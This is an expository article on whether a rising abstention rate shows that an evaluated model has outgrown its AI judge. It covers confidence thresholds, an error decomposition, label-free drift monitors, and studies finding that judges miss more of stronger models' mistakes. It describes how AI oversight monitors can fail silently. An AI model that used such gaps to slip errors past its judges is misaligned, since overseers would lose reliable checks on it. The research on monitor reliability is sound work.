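# Abstention rates as a sign that a model has outgrown its AI judge

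## AI judges that can decline to rule

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of another model, called the evaluated model. The evaluated model may be a finished product that a company wants to rank against its rivals, or it may still be in training. Developers use AI judges because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a critique of the practice, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) list three uses: measuring model performance, improving models through training rewards or feedback, and producing data such as annotations.

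Some AI judges can abstain when they are unsure and pass the case to a stronger judge or a person. This is called escalation. If the evaluated model keeps improving while its judge stays the same, the judge may eventually abstain more often, and the system's operator could take the rising rate as a sign that the model has outgrown its judge. This sign would be easy to track, but whether it would appear depends on how judges abstain and on what "outgrown" means.

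### What a judge sees

In single-answer grading, the judge reads a question and one answer and returns a score or a label such as "correct". In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of both formats, noted a drawback of each. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing 10 models takes 45 match-ups and comparing 100 takes 4,950. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise preferences do when the judge changes.

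The formats also tend to differ in what makes a verdict right. A factual answer is either correct or not, but open-ended writing is usually judged by human preference. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) count a pairwise verdict as right when it matches the choice of most human annotators. A wrong verdict there is a disagreement with that majority, which is a less clear-cut error than accepting a false answer.

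A bigger difference is whether the judge has a reference, a trusted answer such as an entry in an answer key. With a reference, the judge mostly has to compare answers. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, ten maths questions with two candidate answers each, in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials. Instructions to reason step by step reduced that to 6, and a reference answer reduced it to 3. Twenty trials on a 2023 model is thin evidence, but benchmark designers rely on the same principle. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives every grader the reference answer, the full solution or both, so the graders did not need to be as strong as the models under test.

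Without a reference answer, a judge can rely only on what it learned in training and any tools it has, such as web search. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) point out in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* that trusted answers are expensive to collect, and that none exist in advance when models work as agents on open-ended queries. A stronger model is most likely to outgrow a judge that has no reference answers.

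### Two routes to abstention

The simplest way to let a judge abstain is to give it a label for doing so. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had nine models grade answers to medical questions as Correct, Incorrect or Abstain. Abstain was for raters who lacked the expertise to judge an answer confidently. Ten physicians used the same labels, which allows a comparison of when models and doctors decline. Labels can also give the reason for abstaining. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied fact-checking judges that could answer "not enough evidence" or, where the evidence pointed both ways, "conflicting".

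The other route runs through a number. The judge rules on every case and attaches a confidence, a number meant to reflect the chance that the verdict is right. A separate rule then withholds any verdict whose confidence is too low. Xu traces the idea to Chow's 1957 rule for character recognition, under which a machine refuses to classify a character when no candidate is probable enough. Jung and colleagues apply it to judges. Write f(x) for the verdict on case x, c(x) for the confidence and λ for the threshold:

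deliver f(x) if c(x) ≥ λ; otherwise deliver nothing.

A judge's confidence can be estimated in several ways. One is to use the probability the model assigns to its verdict as it writes it. Another is to ask the model for a number. A third is to ask the same judge several times and measure how often its verdicts agree. Jung and colleagues built a variant of this called Simulated Annotators, which shows the judge sample preferences from a different person on each run and averages the results, so disagreement among the imitated people lowers the confidence.

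These routes can give different results on the same case. One of Xu's examples is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence file refuted it for healthy people but added a qualification about long use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease, so the benchmark's answer was "conflicting". A panel of three judges could have chosen that label but returned "refutes" at an average confidence of 0.96, which is too high for any sensible threshold to have stopped the verdict.

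However a judge comes to abstain, its abstention rate is the share of cases on which it gives no verdict. Researchers describe such a judge by its coverage, which is the share of cases it decides, and its error rate on those cases, as in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). For example, a judge that abstains on 200 of 1,000 cases and gets 80 of the other 800 wrong has an abstention rate of 20%, a coverage of 80% and an error rate of 10%. If the judge abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, each of those 80 is a confident error, meaning a wrong verdict whose confidence met the threshold.

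### Calibration and discrimination

A judge's confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways, and the difference matters for abstention. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the observed share of right verdicts. If a well-calibrated judge assigns 0.75 confidence to each of a hundred verdicts, about 75 should be right. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level.

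Here are two invented judges, each with 200 verdicts of which 140 are right.

| Judge (illustrative) | Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| A | 0.65 | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| B | 0.95 | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Judge A is perfectly calibrated, but with a confidence threshold of 0.70 it abstains on half its cases, discarding 65 correct verdicts and still delivering 25 wrong ones. The error rate among delivered verdicts drops only from 30% to 25%. Judge B is badly calibrated, with an average confidence of about 0.94 and a success rate of 70%, but a threshold of 0.92 removes all of its errors and none of its correct verdicts. B is much better for deciding when to abstain, provided someone has found the right threshold, which requires a set of cases with known answers.

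Real judges can resemble judge A. Jung and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, as a judge on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended chat answers. They measured calibration by the average gap between confidence and success rate, where 0 is perfect. They measured discrimination by the chance that a random right verdict carries more confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is a coin flip. Judge A scores 0.56 on this second measure and judge B scores 1. When they used the raw probability of the verdict as confidence, GPT-3.5 had a calibration gap of 0.293 and a discrimination score of 0.581. Their new method, Simulated Annotators, cut the gap to 0.058, about a fifth of its size, but raised discrimination only to 0.632, so the judge was only slightly better at marking which of its verdicts were wrong.

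### What it means to outgrow a judge

People who worry that a model has outgrown its AI judge may mean that the model can solve tasks the judge cannot, that the judge's overall accuracy on the model's outputs has fallen, or that the judge misses a larger share of the model's errors. These can happen together, but none of them guarantees the others.

Accuracy and missed errors are easiest to pull apart, with two rates that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, use to score judges. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a share p of the model's answers is correct, then

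accuracy = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (true negative rate).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gets 50 of 100 answers right, and its judge accepts 45 of those and rejects 35 of the 50 wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is 80%. A later version of the model gets 90 right. The judge accepts 81 of them, the same 90% as before, but rejects only 3 of the 10 wrong ones. Its accuracy has risen to 84%, while the share of errors it catches has dropped from 70% to 30%. The accuracy of a judge that leans towards accepting rises as the model improves, because more of the answers are correct. Accuracy can also fall while the share of errors caught stays the same, if the judge starts rejecting correct answers that it can't follow.

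An AI judge is outgrown when it catches too few of the evaluated model's errors for the purpose it serves. The judge in this example may still be good enough for filtering practice questions, since 7 wrong answers in every 100 now get through, down from 15. It is no longer good enough for catching rare and dangerous mistakes, because it finds 3 in 10.

When a model can solve problems that its judge can't, the judge won't necessarily miss anything, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes many attempts to fill in and almost no effort to check. The advantage varies with the task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes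 computational, factual and aesthetic versions of the gap between checking and producing. An example of the aesthetic version is a person who can recognise great prose but can't write it.

Some systems score an answer by how much more probable a trained model makes it than a reference model did. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that such a scorer can verify correct answers accurately even if the trained model can't produce them, because the score depends on a ratio of probabilities. For example, training might raise the probability of a correct proof from one in a billion to two in a billion while leaving the probabilities of wrong proofs unchanged. The score then picks out the correct proof, although the model will almost never write it.

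In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of frontier mathematics, three models checked their own solutions step by step, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. The paper treats this as a reason for optimism that a verifier need not be as capable as the model it checks. But a checker that accepted every step would score exactly the share of correct steps, so exceeding that share is only weak evidence that a model can verify well.

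Zhou and colleagues tested fifteen models as both solvers and judges, and found that judges tend to work out their own solution and compare it with the answer they are given. This removes the advantage of checking over solving, because the judge must then be able to solve the problem itself. On hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it wrongly rejected a correct answer. On average, better solvers were still better judges.

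The link between solving a question and judging an answer to it is much weaker on individual questions. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eleven judges were more likely to judge another model's answer correctly when they could solve the question themselves. It found a correlation below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5, after controlling for whether the answer was correct. A judge may therefore be able to check some answers to questions it can't solve. Judges also make mistakes on questions within their ability. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded elementary maths problems that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it.

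### Would the judge notice?

Using abstention as a warning sign relies on a judge becoming less confident when a question is too hard for it. This plausibly happens because a judge that can't settle a question should give different verdicts when asked repeatedly, or split its probability between "correct" and "incorrect", and either would lower its confidence below the threshold. Jung and colleagues provide some support for this. They report that, with Simulated Annotators, judges weaker than GPT-4 were less accurate but could still often predict when their verdicts would match human ones. They therefore let cheaper judges rule first and escalate the doubtful cases. Their judges date from 2024 or earlier, but the idea doesn't depend on those particular models.

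The rival expectation is that the judge won't notice when its verdicts are unreliable. Badshah and colleagues describe two such failures. The judge may lack the knowledge to tell a correct answer from a plausible fabrication, or it may have the knowledge and hallucinate anyway. They call both failures silent because nothing in the verdict shows that it is unreliable. Zhou and colleagues' case studies suggest why this would get worse as models improve. Weak models' wrong answers often contradict themselves, while strong models' wrong answers stay consistent with an early mistake. A judge that looks for contradictions would find none, so it would have no more reason to doubt these answers than correct ones. Jung and colleagues themselves found that the usual confidence measures overestimate how often judges agree with people.

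If abstention rates can show that a model has outgrown its AI judge, the judge should abstain more often as its true negative rate falls, meaning that it misses more errors. On the rival view, its abstention rate stays flat or might even drop, because the judge accepts a stronger model's answers more readily.

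## What an abstention rate can and cannot reveal about a judge's errors

The operator of an AI judge usually has its verdicts and confidences but not the right answers, so a rising abstention rate can warn of errors only if those errors affect the confidences. Simple algebra shows which errors do.

### Splitting a change in the error rate

Suppose the judge rules on every case and the operator withholds the low-confidence verdicts afterwards. Let p(c) be the share of all verdicts that carry confidence c, and let q(c) be the chance that a verdict at that confidence is right. Plotted as bars, the shares p(c) form the judge's confidence histogram. The error rate over all verdicts, including the withheld ones, is

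error = Σ (1 − q(c)) × p(c),

where Σ is a sum over all confidence levels. Suppose the evaluated model then improves and the error rate changes. Subtracting the old rate from the new one and regrouping gives

error_new − error_old = Σ (1 − q_old)(p_new − p_old) + Σ (q_old − q_new) p_new.

The first sum, the histogram term, is the extra error that comes from verdicts moving between confidence levels, if each level stays as reliable as it was. An operator who has measured q_old once, on cases with known answers, can calculate this term for any later period just by counting the verdicts at each confidence level. The second sum, the reliability term, is the extra error that comes from verdicts at the same confidence being right less often. Calculating it requires q_new, and therefore the right answers to new cases.

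The abstention rate is less informative than the histogram because it measures only the share of verdicts below the threshold λ. Suppose a calibrated judge with a threshold of 0.80 gives half of its verdicts at 0.99 confidence, and its confidence in those verdicts drops to 0.85 when it evaluates a stronger model's answers. If the judge is still calibrated, half of its verdicts now have a 15% chance of being wrong instead of 1%. Its error rate has therefore risen by 7 percentage points, but its abstention rate hasn't changed because 0.85 is still above the threshold.

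The reliability term can be large while the whole histogram stands still. Here are two invented judges, each with a threshold of 0.80.

| Confidence (illustrative) | Verdicts, either judge | Wrong, judge C | Wrong, judge D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 5 | 110 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.60 (withheld) | 100 | 40 | 40 |

Both judges abstain on 100 of 1,000 cases and deliver 900 verdicts. Judge C gets 45 of the 900 wrong (5%) and judge D gets 270 wrong (30%). An operator could not tell the two apart from their confidences alone. If D is C a year later, grading a better model, the histogram term is zero. The reliability term is 0.21 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.225, which is the whole rise in the error rate over all 1,000 verdicts, including the 100 withheld, from 8.5% to 31%.

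An abstention rate can rise only slightly when a judge's accuracy collapses. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each option on a fixed list and which some developers use as cheap judges. In one test the researchers deleted the correct option from each list, so every answer was wrong. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, abstained on 14.2% of these questions under one of their abstention rules, compared with 9.3% when they only changed the order of the options. Abstention was about 5 points higher, while the error rate among delivered answers rose from 5.9% to 100%. These figures come from a single training run with about 150 to 200 questions per test, and no stronger model was involved.

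### When a rising rate is a valid alarm

The abstention rate is a valid warning sign if q stays stable, meaning that verdicts at each confidence level are right as often as before. The reliability term is then zero, and any rise in the error rate must come from verdicts moving between levels. The judge doesn't have to be calibrated, but any overconfidence must stay constant. For example, if its verdicts at 0.95 confidence are right 70% of the time both this year and next, the operator can allow for the gap between 95% and 70%.

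A rising abstention rate can alert the operator before the delivered verdicts get worse. Suppose judge C stays equally reliable at every confidence level, but the answers get harder, and its 1,000 verdicts now include 280 at 0.60, 320 at 0.90 and 400 at 0.99. Its abstention rate rises from 10% to 28%. Its error rate over all verdicts rises from 8.5% to 14.8%, and the histogram term accounts for the whole increase. Of the 720 verdicts it delivers, 36 are wrong, which is still 5%.

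The value of q(c) may change even though the judge has not, because it is an average over every case that receives confidence c. Suppose 90% of the verdicts at 0.95 are on easy cases, where the judge is right 99% of the time, and the other 10% are on fluent but false answers, which it always accepts. Then q(0.95) is about 0.89. If a better model writes false answers that are harder to spot, and the share of fluent false answers rises to 30%, q(0.95) falls to about 0.69.

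Saeed and colleagues set their abstention thresholds to keep the error rate among delivered answers at 10% or below. When Qwen3-4B had to sort banking requests into 77 categories it had not trained on, its accuracy was only about 56%, but in one set of tests it abstained on every request, so it delivered no wrong answers. MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge questions, is more like the model's training data. The model abstained on 33.5% of these questions, up from about 11% on familiar ones, but 16% of the answers it delivered were wrong. The abstention rate rose in both cases, but it understated the problem on MMLU because, as Saeed and colleagues found, the model was confident in its wrong answers there. A stronger model's answers seem more likely to resemble the MMLU questions than the banking requests, since they are usually well written and on familiar subjects.

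The error rate in the decomposition counts every mistaken verdict, including correct answers that the judge rejects, whereas only missed errors show that a model has outgrown its judge. The same algebra works for wrong answers alone, but then an operator can't draw even the confidence histogram without knowing which answers are wrong.

The overall abstention rate can then fall even as the judge abstains on a larger share of wrong answers. Suppose a judge abstains on 40% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones (invented numbers again), and the evaluated model gets half its answers right. The abstention rate is 22.5%. The model then improves until 90% of its answers are right, and its remaining errors are so subtle that the judge abstains on 80% of them. An operator would want the judge to abstain more on such errors, but the overall rate has fallen to 12.5% because there are far fewer wrong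 answers.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that no statistic can solve this problem in general. They considered a classifier, which is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and an operator who knows everything about the old data, including the right labels, and everything about the new inputs except their labels. The operator can determine the classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only by making assumptions that also determine how the right labels depend on those inputs.

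A judge is a classifier whose input is a question with a candidate answer and whose label is the right verdict. It could read exactly the same new answers in two possible worlds, one where the answers it accepts are true and another where many of them are false. Its verdicts, confidences and abstention rate would be the same in both, so an operator can't tell the worlds apart from the judge's behaviour unless they can rule one out in advance. Garg and colleagues conclude that finding a classifier's accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier. An operator who could always measure a judge's errors without labels would therefore already have the information needed to build the best possible judge.

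Their result still allows for methods that assume something about the change, and they discuss two common assumptions. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right label for any given input doesn't, and the old data contained every kind of input found in the new data. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the inputs belonging to each label look the same as before. They give an example in which the same data fit either assumption but the two lead to different error rates, so a method that is right under one is wrong under the other.

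Grading factual answers seems to fit covariate shift in one respect, because whether an answer to a question is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it. But covariate shift also requires the new inputs to be of kinds already in the labelled set. A set collected from last year's model may contain nothing like the mistakes this year's model makes, which would leave the operator with nothing to extrapolate from.

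### Monitors that need no right answers

Engineers faced this problem long before AI judges, when the data reaching spam filters and medical classifiers changed after release. Their methods don't test judges, but several amount to watching an abstention rate, and their failures help show what such a rate can miss.

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) proposes margin density, the measure closest to an abstention rate. It is the share of cases that fall in a classifier's region of uncertainty. In one version, a group of classifiers votes, and a case counts as uncertain if the probabilities of the two classes differ by 0.5 or less. The more probable class then has a probability of at most 0.75, so this margin density is an abstention rate with a threshold of 0.75. When the density moves more than two standard deviations from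 its reference value, the system raises an alarm and requests labels for a few hundred or a few thousand cases to check whether accuracy has dropped.

This worked well on four security datasets covering spam, fraudulent web pages and network attacks. One version raised six alarms, two of them false, and needed labels for 5.3% to 18.9% of cases. Its accuracy was on average within 1.3 points of a system that had labels for every case. But the success depended on a second step that used labels, and on the kind of change in the data.

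The researchers also built small artificial datasets to find where the method fails. In one, every feature shifted at once and the new cases landed far from the uncertain region. The error rate rose by 50 points, while margin density fell by 5 points with one classifier and didn't change with another. In a second dataset, the error rate rose by 41 points and margin density fell by 72 points with one classifier and 19 with the other, because the cases had left an area where the classifier was unsure. Sethi and Kantardzic regard shifts in every feature at once as rare in practice. That may be true of spam, which changes a little at a time, but a new generation of the evaluated model could change the length, style and reasoning of its answers all at once.

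Margin density also fell in some tests on real data. The researchers scrambled the most informative features of six datasets midway through. Accuracy dropped in all six, but with one classifier margin density rose in three and fell in the other three, so they set their alarm to sound on movement in either direction. An operator who watched only for rising abstention would have missed half of these failures. With judges, watching for falls as well can mislead, because the abstention rate can fall when the evaluated model improves and makes fewer mistakes.

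Margin density detects changes in the data because a good classifier spreads its weight over many features. If a change disturbs some of them, the others still point to the old answer, and the conflict makes the classifier uncertain. When Sethi and Kantardzic used a classifier that relied on only a few features, it raised no alarm on the fraudulent web pages, and its accuracy was 86.9%, the same as with no monitoring. By analogy, an AI judge that relies heavily on one cue, such as whether an answer contradicts itself, may have no other cue to make it uncertain once a stronger model's answers stop providing that one.

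Garg and colleagues tried to estimate accuracy itself. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence, picks a confidence threshold on labelled data so that the share of cases below it, which is in effect an abstention rate, equals the error rate. If a classifier is wrong on 8% of labelled cases, the threshold is set so that 8% of them fall below it. If 15% of new cases later fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate is 15%.

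The method was often very accurate on image classifiers. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was off by 0.8 points on average when the new images came from different sources. It did worse when the images belonged to familiar classes but to subtypes absent from training, as when a classifier trained on some breeds of dog must recognise others. Its average error on four such datasets was between 6.6 and 18.3 points. A simpler method reweights the old error rates according to how often each confidence level now occurs. This is the histogram term with q held fixed, so its errors show how far that assumption can be from the truth. It was off by 22 to 32 points on the same four datasets, compared with 6.5 points on the ImageNet photographs from different sources.

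A better model's mistakes are plausibly more like new subtypes of a familiar class than like photographs from a new source. They are still wrong answers, but they are wrong in ways that the judge's labelled examples didn't include.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the classifier's own confidence with a second model that estimates the classifier's errors. They track the share of cases with a high estimated error and sound an alarm when it exceeds the old share by a set margin. The test accounts for continual monitoring, which would otherwise produce more false alarms the longer it went on. The method can work even when the second model is rather poor. In their experiments, that model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but caught between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases, and usually fewer than a quarter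 of its flags were wrong.

Their protection against false alarms also assumes that cases the second model flags despite a low actual error don't become more common than they were at the start. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic tests. Whether the alarm sounds when it should depends on the second model continuing to flag the new errors. For a judge, the second model would have to recognise the mistakes of a model that didn't exist during its own training.

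Another approach ignores confidence and counts verdicts. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that finds pneumonia in 0.1% of X-rays one summer and in 5% the following January. The label shift assumption is that pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray. If so, the classifier's error rates on sick and healthy patients haven't changed, and we can calculate the true share of sick patients from the share it reports.

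An operator could apply the same method to a judge. Let a be the share of answers that the judge accepts. If its true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) stay fixed, the share of the evaluated model's answers that are correct is

p = (a − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

The invented judge described earlier accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones when the model was right half the time. It accepted 60% of all answers, from which the formula correctly estimates that 50% were right. When the model reached 90%, the judge accepted 88% of its answers but rejected only 30% of the wrong ones. With the old rates, the formula overestimates both the model's accuracy, at about 97% instead of 90%, and the judge's, at 89% instead of 84%. The method assumes that wrong answers still look the way they used to, but a judge falls behind mainly when they no longer do.

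Counting verdicts can detect a change that confidence misses. Saeed and colleagues changed the proportions of the correct options in streams of questions, but not the questions themselves. This is roughly what happens when an evaluated model starts getting more answers right. Monitors that used confidence, or the similarity of new inputs to old ones, detected the change in 0% to 1% of the streams. A test on the proportions of predicted options detected it in 95% of streams for the smaller of two models and 99% for the larger, after about 36 questions. The test also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, against a target of 5%. The change was fairly harmless, since the larger model's accuracy was 91% or 87%, depending on the size of the change, compared with 91% normally. An operator could therefore learn from the test that the mix of verdicts had changed, but not whether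 the judge had got worse.

Disagreement between models is the remaining signal. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) sample many slightly different versions of a classifier and measure how often each contradicts the original on a batch of cases. They record the largest disagreement in each of many batches of old data, and sound an alarm if the largest disagreement in a new batch exceeds, say, 95% of those values. If nothing has changed, this gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. They prove that the method also catches harmful changes and ignores harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the change and the correct labels.

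The natural way to apply this to AI judges is to run one judge several times, or several judges once each, and measure how often they disagree. This catches mistakes only if they cause disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues found that their sampled versions mostly agreed with the main prediction because only the last layer of the network differed, so the team had to add randomness. Repeated runs of a single judge share all their training and may agree on the same wrong verdict. When Garg and colleagues estimated the error rate from the disagreement between two separately trained classifiers, their estimates were off by 21 to 30 points on the four datasets with new subtypes. An earlier spam filter that Sethi and Kantardzic describe used agreement between classifiers as its alarm, but its designers still checked it periodically against labelled emails in case most of the classifiers had gone wrong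 together.

All of these monitors assume that something stays the same when the population changes. Avoiding any such assumption requires collecting some correct answers from the new population. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses a small labelled sample for this purpose.

### Other reasons for abstention to rise

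A rise in the abstention rate may have nothing to do with the evaluated model's ability. The simplest alternative explanation is that the questions got harder. If a company adds graduate-level physics to its test set, the judge may abstain more on the answers of every model, old or new. The operator should care about this loss of accuracy, but the new model didn't cause it. Having the judge grade an old model's answers to the same new questions would separate the two explanations.

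In pairwise comparison, a judge may hesitate because the two answers are about equally good. The nearest experimental evidence comes from another of Saeed and colleagues' tests, in which they added a near-copy of one of the options to each list. Qwen3-4B abstained on 19.6% of questions, compared with 9.3% when they only reordered the options, but its accuracy over all questions was almost the same, at 89.2% and 90.2% respectively. It abstained less often when they removed the correct option, although every answer was then wrong, so ranking the tests by abstention rate would not have ranked them by error rate.

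When a judge compares an improving model with a fixed rival, the rival's answers are clearly better at first, and the judge should decide easily. Abstention should rise as the model catches up and the comparisons become close, then fall once the model is clearly ahead. The peak marks the point at which the model matches its rival, which may be well below the point at which it outgrows the judge. An operator who saw only the rise could easily mistake it for a sign that the model had outgrown the judge.

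An unfamiliar style can also lower a judge's confidence. If a model starts answering in long tables or in another language, the judge might grade these answers correctly but with less certainty. Saeed and colleagues measured how far each question lay from the data their models had trained on, and tried to predict errors from this distance alone. The predictions were close to chance, with discrimination scores of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger, so unfamiliar inputs weren't noticeably more likely to produce errors. Treating unfamiliar inputs as a sign of errors can therefore cause false alarms. Sethi and Kantardzic scrambled the least informative features of their six datasets, which hardly affected accuracy. A monitor that watched the raw data raised twelve false alarms, while one that tracked margin density raised none.

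Some cases have no clear right verdict, and abstaining on them doesn't show that a stronger judge is needed. Suppose ten people compare two poems and six prefer the first. If "right" means agreeing with the majority, low confidence is appropriate, and Jung and colleagues designed Simulated Annotators to produce low confidence on such pairs. These cases may become more common as models improve, if obvious flaws disappear and the choice between two answers comes down to taste.

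Finally, the judge or its settings may have changed. A provider might update the model behind the judge, or someone might edit its prompt to encourage caution. Even a different random seed can change the abstention rate substantially. Saeed and colleagues trained and calibrated the same model three times with different seeds, then tested each copy on the same questions with the correct option missing. Under one abstention rule, the copies abstained on 72%, 14% and 38% of the questions. When the researchers lowered the permitted error rate from 10% to 5%, the same rule led to abstention on every familiar question in five of six runs, mostly because there were too few calibration cases to confirm such a low error rate. An operator unaware of this could tighten the target and see abstention jump to 100% even though the evaluated model had not changed.

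### Four combinations of abstention and error

An operator can see whether the abstention rate is rising, but not whether the error rate is. The error rate here is the one from the decomposition, calculated over all verdicts, including withheld ones. Since each rate may or may not be rising, there are four possible situations.

| | Error rate rising | Error rate flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstention rising** | Harder cases arrive and the judge's confidence drops | Close pairs, a new style or a stricter threshold make the judge withhold verdicts that would have been right |
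| **Abstention flat** | Verdicts at the same confidence become less reliable | The judge is keeping up, or it misses a larger share of a smaller number of errors |

When both rates rise, the warning is genuine, though it may reflect the questions more than the model. How serious it is depends on q. If reliability has held at each confidence level, the delivered verdicts may be as good as before, as they were for judge C at 28% abstention. If reliability has also fallen, as it did on the general knowledge questions that Qwen3-4B answered, the delivered verdicts are worse too, and the abstention rate reflects only part of the decline.

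Rising abstention with a flat error rate is a false alarm. In the decomposition, either the threshold has moved while the histogram has stayed the same, or verdicts have moved to lower confidence levels without becoming less accurate. In the second case, the histogram term is positive and a negative reliability term cancels it. A false alarm still wastes effort, because each extra abstention sends a case to a stronger judge or a person who didn't need to see it.

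Judges C and D have a flat abstention rate and a rising error rate. This is the most dangerous of the four cases because an operator has no reason to investigate. It can also arise when reliability at each confidence level stays the same, if verdicts shift to lower levels that are still above the threshold. The full confidence histogram would show that shift, so operators would do better to keep the histogram than the abstention rate alone.

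A model may have outgrown its judge even when neither rate rises. The judge in the invented example caught fewer errors as the model improved, yet became more accurate overall. A judge could therefore pass a check on both its abstention rate and its accuracy and still miss most of the errors that remain.

A rise in abstention is weaker evidence that a model has outgrown its judge when abstention often rises for other reasons. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has outgrown the judge. Suppose abstention rises in 60% of such cases and in 40% of cases where the judge is still adequate. These figures are invented, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones for AI judges. By Bayes' rule, a rise would increase the chance from 20% to about 27% and a flat rate would lower it to about 14%, so neither observation would settle much. If abstention instead rose in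 90% of the cases where a model had outgrown the judge and in only 10% of the others, a rise would increase the chance to about 69% and a flat rate would lower it to under 3%.

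## How a judge's errors change as the evaluated model improves

A flat abstention rate is most dangerous when the judge is getting worse unnoticed. Several research teams have tested for this decline by giving the same judge answers from models of different strengths. Judges usually missed a larger share of the stronger models' mistakes. Part of this decline may only reflect the judge's threshold for accepting an answer, which an operator can sometimes adjust.

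### The same judge catches fewer of a stronger model's mistakes

Zhou and colleagues ran the most thorough test. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and fourteen open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and covered maths (2,347 problems), general knowledge (1,196) and reasoning in ordinary language (901). Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers marked the attempts against known answers. Each judge then ruled on a sample of every model's attempts without seeing those answers.

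A strong model fails mostly on hard problems, while a weak one also fails on easy ones, so comparing the raw verdicts would have been misleading. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the true negative rate only on problems that each of the fifteen models had got wrong at least once. They drew one wrong answer per model for each problem and averaged the results over eight random draws. They calculated the true positive rate only on problems that every model had solved at least once.

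Judges accepted most correct answers whichever model wrote them, with true positive rates mostly above 0.7 and close to 1 for the strongest evaluated models. But true negative rates, the share of wrong answers that judges rejected, fell substantially as the evaluated model improved, in all three subject areas and for nearly every judge. Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from Alibaba, rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. Random guessing would have rejected about half. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, the average of its two rates would be about 0.59, compared with 0.50 for a judge that accepts everything.

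The pattern held when Zhou and colleagues tried two other prompts, one of which told the judge to solve the problem before ruling, and when they repeated the maths tests with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. It also held for two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict, although their true negative rates fell less steeply. These reasoning judges caught more mistakes on easy problems than on hard ones, whereas the ordinary judges showed no consistent difference. In everyday use, a stronger model's mistakes are mostly on hard problems, so a reasoning judge's true negative rate could fall more than this experiment shows.

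Replacing the judge with a better one helped less as the evaluated model improved. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges. Both missed more of the stronger models' mistakes, and the gap between the two judges narrowed. On the reasoning problems, both rejected fewer than half of the strongest model's wrong answers, and the smaller judge rejected more than GPT-4o. In another test, GPT-4o filtered 64 attempts per problem from Qwen3-4B on 181 maths problems of moderate difficulty. This raised the share of correct answers from 93.8% to 95.4%, whereas a perfect filter would have brought it close to 100%.

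All of these models are well behind the best systems of 2026, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size in frontier models.

### Why a stronger model's mistakes look sound

Zhou and colleagues give an example of a weak model's mistake. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the question asks for the probability that the sum is even. Since 2 is the only even prime, the sum is odd when exactly one of them picks it. Llama-3.1-8B wrote this, but then added the odd cases to the even ones and concluded that the probability was 1. A judge can reject this without knowing that the right answer is 13/18, because two lines of the model's answer contradict each other.

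A strong model's mistakes are rarely obvious. If the model overlooks a case at the start but reasons correctly from there, the judge usually has to solve the problem itself to notice the omission.

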